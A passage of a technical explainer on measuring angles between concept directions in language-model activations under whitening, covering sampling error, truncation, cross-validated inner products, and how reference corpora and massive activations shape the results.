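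The missing Euclidean cosines also affect the interpretation. The paper interprets a negative whitened cosine to mean that improving reasoning moves activations away from safe behaviour. Let R and F be the reasoning and safety directions. A step along R changes the score of the best safety readout by an amount proportional to RᵀΣ⁻¹F, so the interpretation is correct for that score. But the paper measures movement away from safety as an ordinary dot product with F, which changes by RᵀF and can have the opposite sign. In layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, all seven whitened cosines are negative, yet fine-tuning moved activations towards the safety direction in four layers and away from it in three. In layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, the average movement was clearly away from safety.

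The study's remedy, penalising movement along the safety direction during fine-tuning, worked in both models. In the 7B model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 13.3% to 25.3%, while with the penalty the share was 11.3%. This supports using the safety direction as a training target, but it does not test the whitened angle, because the penalty uses only the ordinary dot product and the researchers chose its layers with a different measure.

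### Keeping only the top components

Truncation gives the unseen directions no weight, whereas a small ridge gives them the largest weight. The cosine after truncation is the correlation between the best readouts that use only the top k components.

Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, built a detector on this principle. It flags dialogues in which an assistant breaks an organisation's rules, for example by refusing a discount that it has authority to grant. For each category of rules, the researchers generated 100 examples with a compliant and a non-compliant reply, and used the compliant replies from 80 of them to estimate a mean and covariance. They kept the top 15 principal components, whitened them, and used the length of a new activation in this space as its score:

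√(z₁²/s₁ + … + z₁₅²/s₁₅)

Here zᵢ is the component of the centred activation along eᵢ. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the compliant mean, restricted to 15 dimensions. A high score indicates a likely violation. The remaining examples were used to choose the layer and the threshold.

In Qwen2.5-7B, at most 79 of 3,584 dimensions can have nonzero variance in such a sample. The generated examples are mostly single exchanges, while over 90% of the test dialogues have several turns, so almost any test dialogue would have a large component outside the span, whether or not it broke a rule. With a tiny ridge, that component would dominate the score, so truncation is a sensible choice here.

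The results fit this reasoning but don't isolate the effect of truncation. Rachmil and colleagues compared their truncated detector with a Mahalanobis distance on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector scored 82.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 67.2 for the Mahalanobis distance, and 74.3 against 65.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. A Mahalanobis distance estimated from so few samples needs some regulariser, and a different one might have narrowed the gap. The paper's main comparison gives the detector 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B rather than 82.2, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

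F1 on Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 72.4 and 76.7 as k ranged from 10 to 50. Angles may not be as stable. Each further component can only add to a squared length, but the terms of an inner product can have either sign, so discarding a single component may reverse the total. In the three-coordinate example, keeping two components gives exactly 0°, whatever the third coordinate is. Truncation also makes chance similarity more likely. After whitening, unrelated vectors with no preferred direction typically have a cosine of about 1/√k in size. This is 0.26 for k = 15, so a cosine of −0.20 would be unremarkable.

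The rule for choosing k determines which directions a truncation discards. A pseudoinverse drops only directions with zero sample variance, while a fixed k also drops directions with nonzero variance, however well the sample estimates them. A rule that keeps a given share of the variance depends on the largest eigenvalues, so its effect varies widely between models. At 98%, it would keep most of the components in OPT-6.7B but only two in Qwen3-8B, so every whitened angle in Qwen3-8B would lie in a single plane.

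Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, offers some evidence that the discarded part can matter. Korun whitened 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2-small and kept 256 components, which held 99.7% of the variance. In one comparison, Korun used ambiguous prompts that invite the wrong sense of a word, such as "The seal was broken on the", and prompts about things that do not exist. For each whitened activation, Korun found the highest cosine with any of 40 cluster centres. With 30 prompts of each kind, this maximum cosine differed significantly between the two kinds in 12 of 20 repeated runs, and in 8 after correction for multiple tests.

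Korun then ran the same analysis on only the last 256 components, which the truncation had removed and which hold less than 0.1% of the variance. The difference was significant in 18 of 20 runs, and in 16 after correction. But this analysis used only 15 prompts of each kind. Another measure in the study separated the prompt types with the same 15 but not with 30, so the difference in the last components may also disappear with more prompts.

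## Low-variance directions: amplified noise or hidden signal

Ridge, shrinkage and truncation all reduce the weight of low-variance directions. That helps if those directions contain mostly sampling error, but it discards part of the concept if they contain signal. To see how much error whitening brings in, suppose Σ is known exactly, so the only error is in the concept directions.

### Sampling error after whitening

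A researcher estimates a displacement δ by subtracting the means of two classes, each with m independent examples. The estimate is δ + ε, where the error ε has covariance 2Σ/m and Σ is the within-class covariance. Along an eigenvector eᵢ of Σ with eigenvalue λᵢ, the error has variance 2λᵢ/m.

Whitening multiplies the component along eᵢ by 1/√λᵢ, so the variance of the error changes from 2λᵢ/m to 2/m in every direction. For example, if m = 100, the error has a standard deviation of 1.4 along a direction with variance 100 and 0.014 along a direction with variance 0.01. Whitening multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10, so both become 0.14.

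Whitening scales the true displacement by the same factors. If δᵢ is the displacement's component along eᵢ, whitening doesn't change the ratio of signal to variance, δᵢ²/λᵢ, so no single direction becomes noisier relative to its signal. But whitening does change how much each direction contributes to an inner product. In raw coordinates, most of the error comes from the few directions with the most variance. After whitening, all d directions contribute equally, so error from thousands of directions can obscure a concept that occupies only ten.

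### The same concept measured twice

Suppose two researchers estimate the same displacement from separate sets of examples. Let D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so that D is the separation between the classes in standard deviations of the best readout's score. The two errors are independent, so the whitened inner product of the estimates averages D². Each estimate has an expected squared length of D² + 2d/m. The cosine between them is therefore about

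R = D² / (D² + 2d/m)

which is the reliability of the whitened direction.

With d = 4,096, m = 100 and D² = 16, the error adds 82 to the squared length, so R is 16/98, or 0.16. Two measurements of the same concept come out 81° apart, even though the concept is strong. With Gaussian classes four standard deviations apart, the best linear readout would classify 98% of texts correctly. The cosine has a standard deviation of only about 0.015, so nearly every repetition would give an angle between 79° and 82°.

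When two different concepts are estimated from separate examples, their measured cosine also shrinks, to about the true cosine multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. The table compares the same concept measured twice with two concepts whose true cosine is 0.8, an angle of 37°. In both cases d is 4,096 and D² is 16.

| Examples per class m | Reliability R | Same concept, measured twice | Two concepts truly 37° apart |
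|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 81° | 82° |
| 500 | 0.49 | 60° | 67° |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 49° | 58° |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 25° | 43° |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 18° | 40° |

With 100 examples per class, the angle hardly distinguishes one concept from two.

### When the Euclidean angle is more reliable

In raw coordinates, the squared length of the error averages 2·tr Σ/m, so the corresponding reliability is

R_E = ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2·tr Σ/m)

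Whitening gives a more reliable direction than the Euclidean method when D²/d is larger than ‖δ‖²/tr Σ. Both quantities are averages of the ratios δᵢ²/λᵢ over all directions, but the first weights every direction equally and the second weights each by its variance. Whitening is therefore more reliable when the signal is stronger, relative to the variance, in the low-variance directions. If the whole concept lies along one eigenvector, this requires its eigenvalue to be below the average eigenvalue s̄.

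Suppose half of the 4,096 eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, with D² still 16 and m still 100. For a concept along a direction with variance 1.9, R_E is 0.27, which is better than the whitened value of 0.16. For a concept along a direction with variance 0.1, R_E is only 0.02.

Strong anisotropy favours whitening for most directions, because a few very large eigenvalues pull the average, s̄, above nearly all the others. Holmström and colleagues found 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B in two components, so the remaining 4,094 directions have an average variance of one fiftieth of s̄. A concept that lies among those directions has one fiftieth as much signal relative to error under the Euclidean inner product as under the whitened one. Almost all of the Euclidean error also falls in the plane of the two large components, so two estimates of the same concept could come out at nearly any angle,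 including one above 90°.

Matched pairs change this comparison. If C is the covariance of the difference within a pair, the mean squared error after N pairs is tr(C)/N in raw coordinates and tr(Σ⁻¹C)/N after whitening. For independent texts, C = 2Σ, which gives the earlier formulas. If matching instead cancels all the error along Qwen3-8B's two dominant components and none elsewhere, it removes 98% of the squared Euclidean error. It removes only 2/4,096 of the squared whitened error, which was spread equally over 4,096 directions. Well-matched prompts can therefore give stable Euclidean directions but unstable whitened ones.

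Truncation can greatly increase the reliability of a whitened direction. If 400 of the 4,096 directions hold 12 of the 16 units of D², keeping only those raises the reliability from 0.16 to 12/(12 + 8) = 0.6. In general, dropping a set of directions helps when their average δᵢ²/λᵢ is lower than that of the remaining directions, which cannot be determined from variance alone.

### Split-half reliability and correction for attenuation

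Researchers can measure reliability instead of assuming values for D² and m. They divide the examples of each class into two halves, compute the direction from each half, and take the cosine r between the two results. Because each half has only m/2 examples, r is lower than the reliability of the full direction. The formula that converts one into the other is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) traces this approach to Spearman and Brown, who faced noisy answers to mental tests in 1910. In the case with 100 examples per class, r is 0.09 and the formula gives 0.16.

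The correction for attenuation divides a measured cosine by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities, to estimate what the cosine would be without sampling error. With D² = 16 and m = 100, a true cosine of 0.8 shows up as 0.13, and dividing by 0.16 restores it. The correction also magnifies the remaining random error, to about 0.09 here even if both reliabilities are known exactly, and a corrected value can exceed 1.

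Zeng and colleagues checked their steering vectors this way, in the Euclidean metric. Across random halves of the 100 pairs, the cosine was at least 0.91 for nearly all vectors. The exceptions were the emotion and left–right vectors derived from images in two of the three models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, with values from 0.45 to 0.84. In Emu3.5, the emotion vectors from text and from images had a cosine of only 0.09 in the middle layers. Noise probably doesn't explain this low value, because even at the lowest split-half value, the full image vector has a reliability of 0.62, and correcting for noise raises the cosine only to about 0.12.

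However, the text pairs for each concept come from one template with different subjects filled in, so the template's wording has the same effect on both halves. Comparing random halves shows how much the choice of subjects matters, but not whether another template would give the same direction. The Euclidean figures also do not apply to whitened vectors.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. In *Testing hypotheses about correlations between brain activation patterns*, Diedrichsen, Fu and colleagues observe that many imaging studies describe two conditions as engaging overlapping but partly distinct patterns, although measurement noise alone biases correlations strongly towards zero. They derive a maximum-likelihood estimate of the correlation between the noise-free patterns. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis*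 recommends estimating how well repeated measurements of the same pattern agree, which researchers usually do not do.

### Cross-validated inner products

Instead of correcting a biased cosine afterwards, one can avoid the bias in the inner products. Split the examples into independent parts A and B, and estimate each displacement from both. For concepts 1 and 2, compute

b₁₂ = ½ · (δ̂₁ₐᵀΣ⁻¹δ̂₂ᵦ + δ̂₁ᵦᵀΣ⁻¹δ̂₂ₐ)

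where δ̂₁ₐ is the estimate for concept 1 from part A, δ̂₂ᵦ the estimate for concept 2 from part B, and so on. Each product multiplies two independent errors, which average to zero, so b₁₂ is on average equal to the true δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂. Setting both concepts to 1 gives b₁₁, an unbiased estimate of D². The cosine is b₁₂/√(b₁₁b₂₂).

If the neutral texts are split too, the method also removes the error that two concepts share when they use the same neutral texts. In the earlier example with two perpendicular displacements, each five standard deviations long, sharing 100 neutral texts produced an expected cosine of 0.38. With the split, each product combines one displacement computed from the neutral texts in part A with one computed from those in part B, so b₁₂ averages zero.

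Neuroscientists call b₁₁ the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis distance. An ordinary squared distance between noisy measurements of two patterns is positive even when the underlying patterns are identical. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that this bias grows with the noise, which distorts comparisons between people or brain regions with different noise levels. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that the bias can also impose the structure of the experiment on the results. The angles of exactly 60° and 90° that come from label contrasts are an extreme case of this in language models. The crossnobis estimate instead scatters symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero, so it can be negative (*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*).

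In brain imaging, Σ is the covariance of the measurement noise across voxels, the small volumes in which a scanner records activity. Slides from a 2014 workshop at MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, describe normalising this noise with the map Σ^(-1/2) and testing distance measures by whether two halves of the data yield the same distances. In *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), Walther and colleagues compared the reliability of classification accuracy, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and correlation distance. Ritchie (2022), who re-examined the question with three imaging datasets, cites that work as part of the evidence that noise normalisation makes distances more reliable within a subject. The benefit may not carry over to language models, because it depends on how signal and noise are spread over the eigenvectors.

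The choice of parts determines which kinds of variation count as error. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* took the two parts from different scanning sessions and averaged over 36 such combinations, so the distance between two fingers' patterns included only differences that persisted across sessions. For a language model, part A could use one prompt template and part B another. The inner product would then include only the component of a displacement that both templates share, which random halves do not ensure.

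Cross-validation reduces bias but increases variance. With D² = 16 and m = 100 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, splitting the examples in half once gives an estimate of D² with a standard error of about 2.8. Dividing them into many small parts and averaging over all pairs of parts lowers the standard error to about 2.1. The standard error is still 1.8 when the true D² is zero, so a concept needs a D² of about 3.6, or a separation of 1.9 standard deviations, to be two standard errors above zero.

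This problem affects the cosine through its denominator. If b₁₁ is negative, the cosine is undefined, and if it is close to zero, the cosine can be far above 1. Even when both lengths are positive, a ratio of unbiased estimates is itself biased. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) makes the related point that cross-validation removes the noise bias from Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances but cannot do so in the same way for the correlation distance, which is also a ratio. It is safer to report b₁₂, b₁₁ and b₂₂ with their standard errors, and to report the angle only when both lengths are clearly positive. An error in Σ remains in any case because it affects both parts alike.

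A simpler alternative is to subtract the expected error, 2d/m, from the ordinary squared length. This works if the examples are independent and Σ is their true within-class covariance. Cross-validation requires only that the two parts be independent.

### Noisy dimensions in concept subspaces

Subspaces make the problem worse because orthonormalising gives every direction unit length, whether it holds a large difference between classes or only sampling error. Suppose ten languages truly differ along five dimensions. Their ten estimated means still span nine dimensions, and the other four contain only error. If the real differences are large enough, two independent measurements of this subspace would have five small whitened angles and four angles within about 4° of a right angle. The mean squared cosine could not be much above 5/9, even though the two subspaces represent the same languages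 in the same model.

Without whitening, noisy dimensions can make concept subspaces look falsely aligned. Their sampling error has covariance 2Σ/m, so it points mostly along the top eigenvectors of Σ, which are the same for every concept. If two components hold nearly all the variance in a model, two unrelated planes made of sampling error would almost coincide in the Euclidean metric. In the whitened metric, spurious angles tend towards 90°.

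Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, provide data for judging the size of this problem for Euclidean angles. They studied how models refuse requests in five categories, such as copyright violations and deception. For each category, they trained on 60 of 100 requests and took the difference between the last-token activations under an instruction to comply and an instruction to refuse. After removing two directions related to the decision itself, they kept the top two principal components of these differences as the category's subspace. They then refitted the subspaces to resampled training data. The table compares the overlap between refits, measured as a mean squared cosine, with the overlap between different categories.

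| Model | Same category, refitted | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sharma and colleagues compare the first column with random planes, which overlap by less than 0.001, and conclude that the subspaces are stable. The second column is a stricter comparison. In Mistral-7B, a category's plane is no closer to its own refit than to the planes of other categories, so an overlap of 0.33 could mean that the categories share one plane and differ only through sampling error. The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the refits come from one layer and the other figures are averages over the last twelve. But the resampled datasets share many examples, so planes fitted to entirely separate examples would probably agree even less.

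An experiment by Sharma and colleagues with subspaces of different sizes suggests that extra dimensions capture little more of the concept itself. In Gemma-2-9B, they projected a category's subspace out of the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for refusing, in log-probability units. Going from two dimensions to three left the effect on the same category at about 4.2 but raised the average effect on other categories from 3.8 to 5.1. They think the third dimension captures variation common to several categories. Sampling error could also contribute, because in raw coordinates this error lies mainly along high-variance directions that many categories may use.

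A split-half check also helps. One can compute the principal angles between the subspaces estimated from each half of the data, keep only the directions that appear in both, and measure the angle to another concept on separate examples. With cross-validated inner products, the matrix that replaces AᵀΣ⁻¹A may have negative eigenvalues, which makes the Cholesky step in the solve form fail. Directions that produce such eigenvalues have no measurable signal and should be dropped.

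### Evidence for signal in quiet directions

The evidence so far counts against full whitening when examples are few, but the low-variance directions it amplifies may hold much of what distinguishes concepts. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) argue in *Concepts Whisper* that word-level concepts lie mostly in these directions. Their main experiment covers 17 base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: nine from the Qwen family, two each from Llama and Gemma, and one each from Mistral, SmolLM2, OLMoE and JetMoE.

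The 27 concepts come from lists of 4 to 228 word pairs. Ten concern verb forms, seven concern meaning, six are other grammatical contrasts, and four are pairs of languages. For each concept, Acharya and colleagues averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of the paired words. They measured where this direction lies among the eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix's covariance. They used an uncentred covariance with a small ridge, but the effect also appears with other versions.

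To compute their score, the Gini deviation, they order the eigenvectors from high to low variance and plot the cumulative share of the concept direction's squared length against the cumulative share of the variance. The score is the area under this curve minus 0.5, the area under the diagonal. A negative score means the direction lies towards the low-variance end.

A direction scores zero if its squared length is divided among the eigenvectors in the same proportions as the variance. A direction with equal squared length along every eigenvector therefore gets a negative score whenever the variances are unequal. For example, if three eigenvectors have 70%, 20% and 10% of the variance, a direction with a third of its squared length along each has an area under its curve of 0.30 and a score of −0.20.

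The concept directions scored −0.282 on average, with a negative mean in all 17 models. Fifteen additional categories of meaning gave almost the same result. But random directions in the same models scored between −0.16 and −0.28. The concept directions were closer to the low-variance end than random directions from the same model in 13 of the 17 models, by an average of 0.082. Most of the −0.282 therefore comes from the shape of the spectrum, and less than a third is specific to concepts.

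Nine of the 13 models where the result holds are Qwen models, so the 13 are not fully independent evidence. The result fails in both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Counted by family, it holds in four and fails in three.

Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with two methods that do not subtract means. Sparse autoencoder features scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models, and linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. These values differ clearly from zero, but they all fall within the range of random directions. The probes can be compared directly with the other directions in Qwen2.5-3B, where random directions scored −0.175 and differences of means scored −0.272. The probes therefore reproduced the negative sign but almost none of the gap between differences of means and random directions.

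Part-of-speech classification gives more direct evidence that low-variance directions carry information. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of 13 parts of speech a word belongs to, using only the top tenth or the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors. The bottom tenth holds 1.5% to 2.6% of the unembedding variance, compared with 26% to 40% for the top tenth. Across eight models, the classifiers reached 51% to 63% accuracy with the bottom tenth and 55% to 64% with the top tenth. The bottom tenth gave higher accuracy in two Qwen2.5 models. With all dimensions, accuracy was 78% to 86%.

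They also added either the top-tenth or the bottom-tenth part of each concept direction to a model's activations while it processed ten Wikipedia passages, and measured how well it predicted the text. At moderate strengths, the top part disrupted prediction more than the bottom part did in four of five models. This result fits both views of the low-variance part, because a component made of noise could also be harmless. Whether the bottom part still steers the model towards the concept is untested.

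### Low variance in which matrix

These experiments measure variance in the unembedding matrix, and a direction with low variance there can have high variance in the activations. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 4 in the unembedding matrix and 1 in the activations, while a second has 0.01 and 100. Whitening with the unembedding covariance stretches the second coordinate tenfold, while whitening with the activation covariance shrinks it to a tenth. Concepts along the second coordinate would be in the low-variance tail by Acharya and colleagues' measure, but whitening with the activation covariance would suppress them.

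Something like this may have happened in Qwen3-8B. On average, half of a concept direction's squared length lay in eigenvectors that together hold less than 0.1% of the unembedding variance, compared with 22% for random directions. This may be because a few dominant activation components lie in directions where the unembedding matrix has little variance. Any difference between average activations would then tend to lie there, whatever the concept. A comparison with differences between the activations of randomly paired words could rule this out, which the comparison with isotropic random directions cannot do.

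The same confusion affects the paper's claim that its probes are a conservative test because their regularisation favours high-variance directions. Those directions have high variance in the activations but may have low variance in the unembedding matrix.

Acharya and colleagues did use randomly paired words as a comparison for the unembedding rows. In four models, differences between the rows of paired concept words scored about +0.07, against −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. The same concepts thus lie towards the high-variance end as unembedding rows and, in most models, towards the low-variance end as activations. The theory behind the causal inner product suggests a shift in this direction, because Park and colleagues obtain a concept's activation direction by multiplying its unembedding direction by the inverse of the unembedding covariance, which enlarges the low-variance components.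 The contrast may therefore reflect the difference between reading out a concept and displacing activations along it, rather than concepts moving into low-variance directions as the model processes text.

Acharya and colleagues list the spectrum of the activation covariance among the questions they leave open. For the whitened angle it is the one that matters, and cross-validation can answer it one concept at a time. Estimate Σ and its eigenvectors from separate reference data, and the displacement from two independent halves A and B of the examples. For each eigenvector, compute

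tᵢ = (eᵢᵀδ̂ₐ)(eᵢᵀδ̂ᵦ) / λᵢ

On average, tᵢ equals the true ratio δᵢ²/λᵢ, which is zero for a direction without signal. The sum of tᵢ over all eigenvectors is the crossnobis estimate of D². Single values are too noisy to use, but summing over bands of eigenvectors reduces the relative noise enough to make them useful. With 100 examples per class, the sum over the 1,000 lowest-variance directions has a standard error of about 1.3 if they contain no signal. If they held 4 of a total D² of 16, the sum would be about three standard errors above zero, and truncating them would discard a quarter of the squared separation between the classes.

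## How the reference data shape the angle

The true value of a whitened angle depends on the reference data, because its cosine is the correlation between two readout scores over those data. More samples from one corpus bring the estimate closer to the true value for that corpus, but the true angle between the same two directions can still differ from one corpus to another.

### The same directions in different corpora

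Suppose activations move by δ₁ when a text is formal instead of informal and by δ₂ when it is French instead of English. The two displacements add. Let Σ be the covariance within each of the four kinds of text, and suppose that after whitening with Σ, each displacement is four standard deviations long and their cosine is 0.5, an angle of 60°.

Now take three corpora in which half the texts are formal and half are French, but the correlation r between the two labels differs. Put the displacements into the columns of a matrix A, and let K be the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the labels, coded as 0 or 1. The covariance of a whole corpus is Σ + AKAᵀ, and the whitened inner products between the displacements are the entries of

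(M⁻¹ + K)⁻¹, with M = AᵀΣ⁻¹A

M has 16 on its diagonal and 8 off it, and K has 0.25 on its diagonal and 0.25r off it. The cosine between δ₁ and δ₂ is 0.125 − 0.75r.

| Corpus | r | Angle between δ₁ and δ₂ | Angle between differences of class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| French texts mostly formal | 0.6 | 109° | 39° |
| Labels unrelated | 0 | 83° | 83° |
| French texts mostly informal | −0.6 | 55° | 129° |

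The third column uses δ₁ and δ₂, which matched pairs of texts would provide. The last column uses plain differences of class means from the same corpus. The model is the same in all three rows, but a correlation between the labels moves the two angles in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with these concepts.

### Adding variance along one direction

Most choices of reference data add or remove variance along a few directions. If a choice adds k·eeᵀ to the covariance, for some vector e, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inner product:

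uᵀ(Σ + k·eeᵀ)⁻¹v = uᵀΣ⁻¹v − k·(uᵀΣ⁻¹e)(vᵀΣ⁻¹e) / (1 + k·eᵀΣ⁻¹e)

Adding variance along e lowers the inner product and usually widens the angle when the two concepts have components of the same sign along e. When the signs are opposite, it usually narrows the angle. When k is very large, e effectively drops out of the comparison. Removing variance has the opposite effect. As the variance along an eigenvector approaches zero, the angle tends to 0° if the components along it have the same sign and to 180° if they have opposite signs.

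### Total and within-class covariance

A researcher who computes the covariance from texts with and without concept 1 adds variance along the concept itself. If p is the share of texts with the concept and Σ is now the covariance within its two classes, the total covariance is

Σ_T = Σ + p(1 − p)·δ₁δ₁ᵀ

Write k for p(1 − p), a and b for the squared within-class lengths δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₁ and δ₂ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂, and c for the within-class cosine. The formula for added variance, with e = δ₁, gives

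- δ₁ᵀΣ_T⁻¹δ₁ = a / (1 + ka)
- δ₁ᵀΣ_T⁻¹δ₂ = c√(ab) / (1 + ka)
- δ₂ᵀΣ_T⁻¹δ₂ = b·(1 + ka(1 − c²)) / (1 + ka)

Dividing the second line by the square root of the product of the other two gives the total-covariance cosine:

c / √(1 + p(1 − p)·a·(1 − c²))

With p = 0.5, a = 16 and c = 0.5, the square root is 2 and the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the angle rises from 60° to 76°. If only 1% of the texts contain the concept, the angle rises only to 62°. Including a single concept's contrast never changes the sign of the cosine, but it moves the angle towards 90°, most strongly for well-separated concepts in balanced data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* uses balanced data, with half harmful and half harmless prompts. If its safety direction resembles the difference between the two kinds of prompt, the choice of prompts has shrunk that direction's cosine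 with other directions.

The total covariance is right for predicting how two scores will vary together on a particular mix of texts, such as the traffic that a probe will monitor. The within-class covariance suits comparisons between corpora or models, because it removes the effect of how often each concept occurs. It also suits testing whether two concepts overlap apart from their co-occurrence, but then the researcher has to subtract the mean of every combination of labels. For example, subtracting only the formal and informal means leaves the French–English contrast in the covariance.

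A middle course is to keep the contrast between classes in the reference data but fix each class's share. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres activations on the average of the class means, so the centre does not shift towards the larger class. Also giving each class equal weight in the covariance would fix the class share p at 0.5 for two classes. The same method removes from a concept's displacement the directions in which the other classes vary more than the target class. This step relies on the classes having different covariances. If they do, even the within-class covariance depends on p, because it averages the covariances of the two classes in proportion to their size.

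### Task prompts or general text

The concept under study is more common in task prompts than in general text, which increases the variance along the concept's directions and pushes angles towards 90°. Topic, genre and language hardly vary in task prompts, which reduces the variance along those directions and gives them more weight.

The second effect can be large. Suppose two displacements each have a component of 0.6 along a topic direction, left over from the prompts that defined them, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each have length 1 after whitening. If the reference data are general text, where the variance along the topic direction is 9, the shared component adds 0.36/9 = 0.04 to the inner product, and the angle is 88°. With prompts about one subject, where that variance is 0.09, the shared component adds 4 and the angle is 37°.

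No published study appears to have computed whitened angles between the same concept subspaces using two different activation corpora. The nearest controlled comparison comes from speaker recognition, where a system turns each recording into a vector and scores pairs of vectors using the covariances within and between speakers. *Autoencoder based Domain Adaptation for Speaker Recognition under Insufficient Channel Information* (Shon, Mun and colleagues, 2017) varied the source of these covariances and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

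| Source of the covariances | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Same collection as the test recordings | 2.33% |
| A different collection of telephone speech | 5.70% |
| Same collection, one telephone number per speaker | 9.34% |

Shon and colleagues attribute the restricted set's poor result to missing variation between telephones. The set still held 25,640 calls from 3,787 speakers, so its size does not explain the result. Directions that reflect the telephone had too little variance within each speaker, so the scoring gave them too much weight. Prompts built from one template create the same risk for concept angles, because they match the task but lack variation found in other texts.

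In that study, replacing only the data for a separate whitening step barely changed the error. With scoring covariances from the other collection, the error was 5.70% or 5.66%, depending on the whitening data. The difference was probably small because the scoring covariances were computed from already whitened vectors and so largely compensated for the change.

*Recursive Whitening Transformation for Speaker Recognition on Language Mismatched Condition* (2017) proposes whitening with several sub-corpora in sequence. For angles, the earlier steps would have no effect. If W₁ whitens the first corpus and W₂ whitens the second corpus after W₁ has transformed it, the combined inner product is

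W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = Σ₂⁻¹

and only the last corpus counts, unless a nonlinear step such as rescaling vectors to unit length comes in between. A researcher who wants both corpora to count can average their covariances with chosen weights.

The relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the methods tested in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), also uses two corpora. It subtracts a distance fitted on C4, a large collection of web text, from one fitted on the task. An input gets a high score if it is unusual for the task but ordinary as general text, and a low score if it is unusual for both. The same subtraction doesn't work for angles, because Σ_task⁻¹ − Σ_C4⁻¹ can give a vector a negative squared length. Reporting the angle under each covariance avoids this problem.

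### Which token positions

The word at the current position accounts for much of the variation in activations between tokens. If the reference data contain only last tokens, and every prompt ends in a question mark, that variation largely disappears. The directions that distinguish words then have small eigenvalues, so whitening gives them a large weight. This moves the measured angle towards the angle between the two concepts within those directions alone.

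Averaging activations over a text, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* does for generated answers, also changes the relative size of the eigenvalues. If tokens in the same text have a correlation of c along some direction with variance s, the average over m tokens has variance

s·(1 + (m − 1)c)/m

Averaging activations over m = 100 tokens of a text leaves 1% of the variance in a direction that changes independently from token to token, and about half in a direction whose values have correlation c = 0.5 between tokens. Whitening with the covariance of these averages therefore gives the token-level direction about 50 times more weight, relative to the text-level one, than whitening with a single-token covariance does. The covariance should come from the same kind of position as the concept directions, unless the researcher has a reason to mix them.

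### The first token and massive activations

The first token of a text can outweigh all the others. In many models, a few tokens have massive activations, which hardly depend on the text and have some coordinates thousands of times larger than usual. The beginning-of-sequence token is a special marker that often opens the input. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models, typically within the first few layers.

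They proved that the largest squared singular value of the matrix of activations for one text is at least M + αR, where M is now the squared length of the first activation, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α is the fraction of R that lies along the first activation's direction. If the first activation has length 100 and each of 999 others has length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 999, so one direction holds at least 90.9% of the total squared length. If the first has length 1,000, that direction holds at least 99.9%.

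Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause in Llama-3-8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the opening token. The entropy of the spectrum, which is near zero when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

Their matrices are uncentred, but centring over many texts does not remove the effect. First tokens have almost identical activations, far from those of other tokens. In texts of 1,000 tokens, first tokens make up a share p = 0.001 of all tokens, and p(1 − p) times their squared distance from the other tokens is again about 91% or 99.9% of the variance. This could explain Qwen3-8B's two dominant components if their reference sample included first tokens.

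This extra eigenvalue affects exact whitening fairly little, because whitening gives its direction almost no weight and leaves the others unchanged. But it also raises the average eigenvalue, so shrinkage towards that average can change the angle substantially. In the 99.9% case, 5% shrinkage adds about 50 times the average variance of the other directions to every eigenvalue, and the angle becomes nearly Euclidean.

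The effect on readouts is the opposite, because their inner product uses Σ instead of Σ⁻¹. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads this way, multiplying each head's weight matrix by the principal axes of a centred dataset, scaled by how much the data vary along them, and taking the cosine between the results. This cosine uses the inner product tr(W₁ΣW₂ᵀ), up to a constant. If first tokens supply 91% of the variance, the similarity of two heads depends mostly on how they act on one direction.

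Dropping position one does not always solve the problem:

- **Gemma:** *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the input began with the special token. Gemma 3 models had smaller ones without it.
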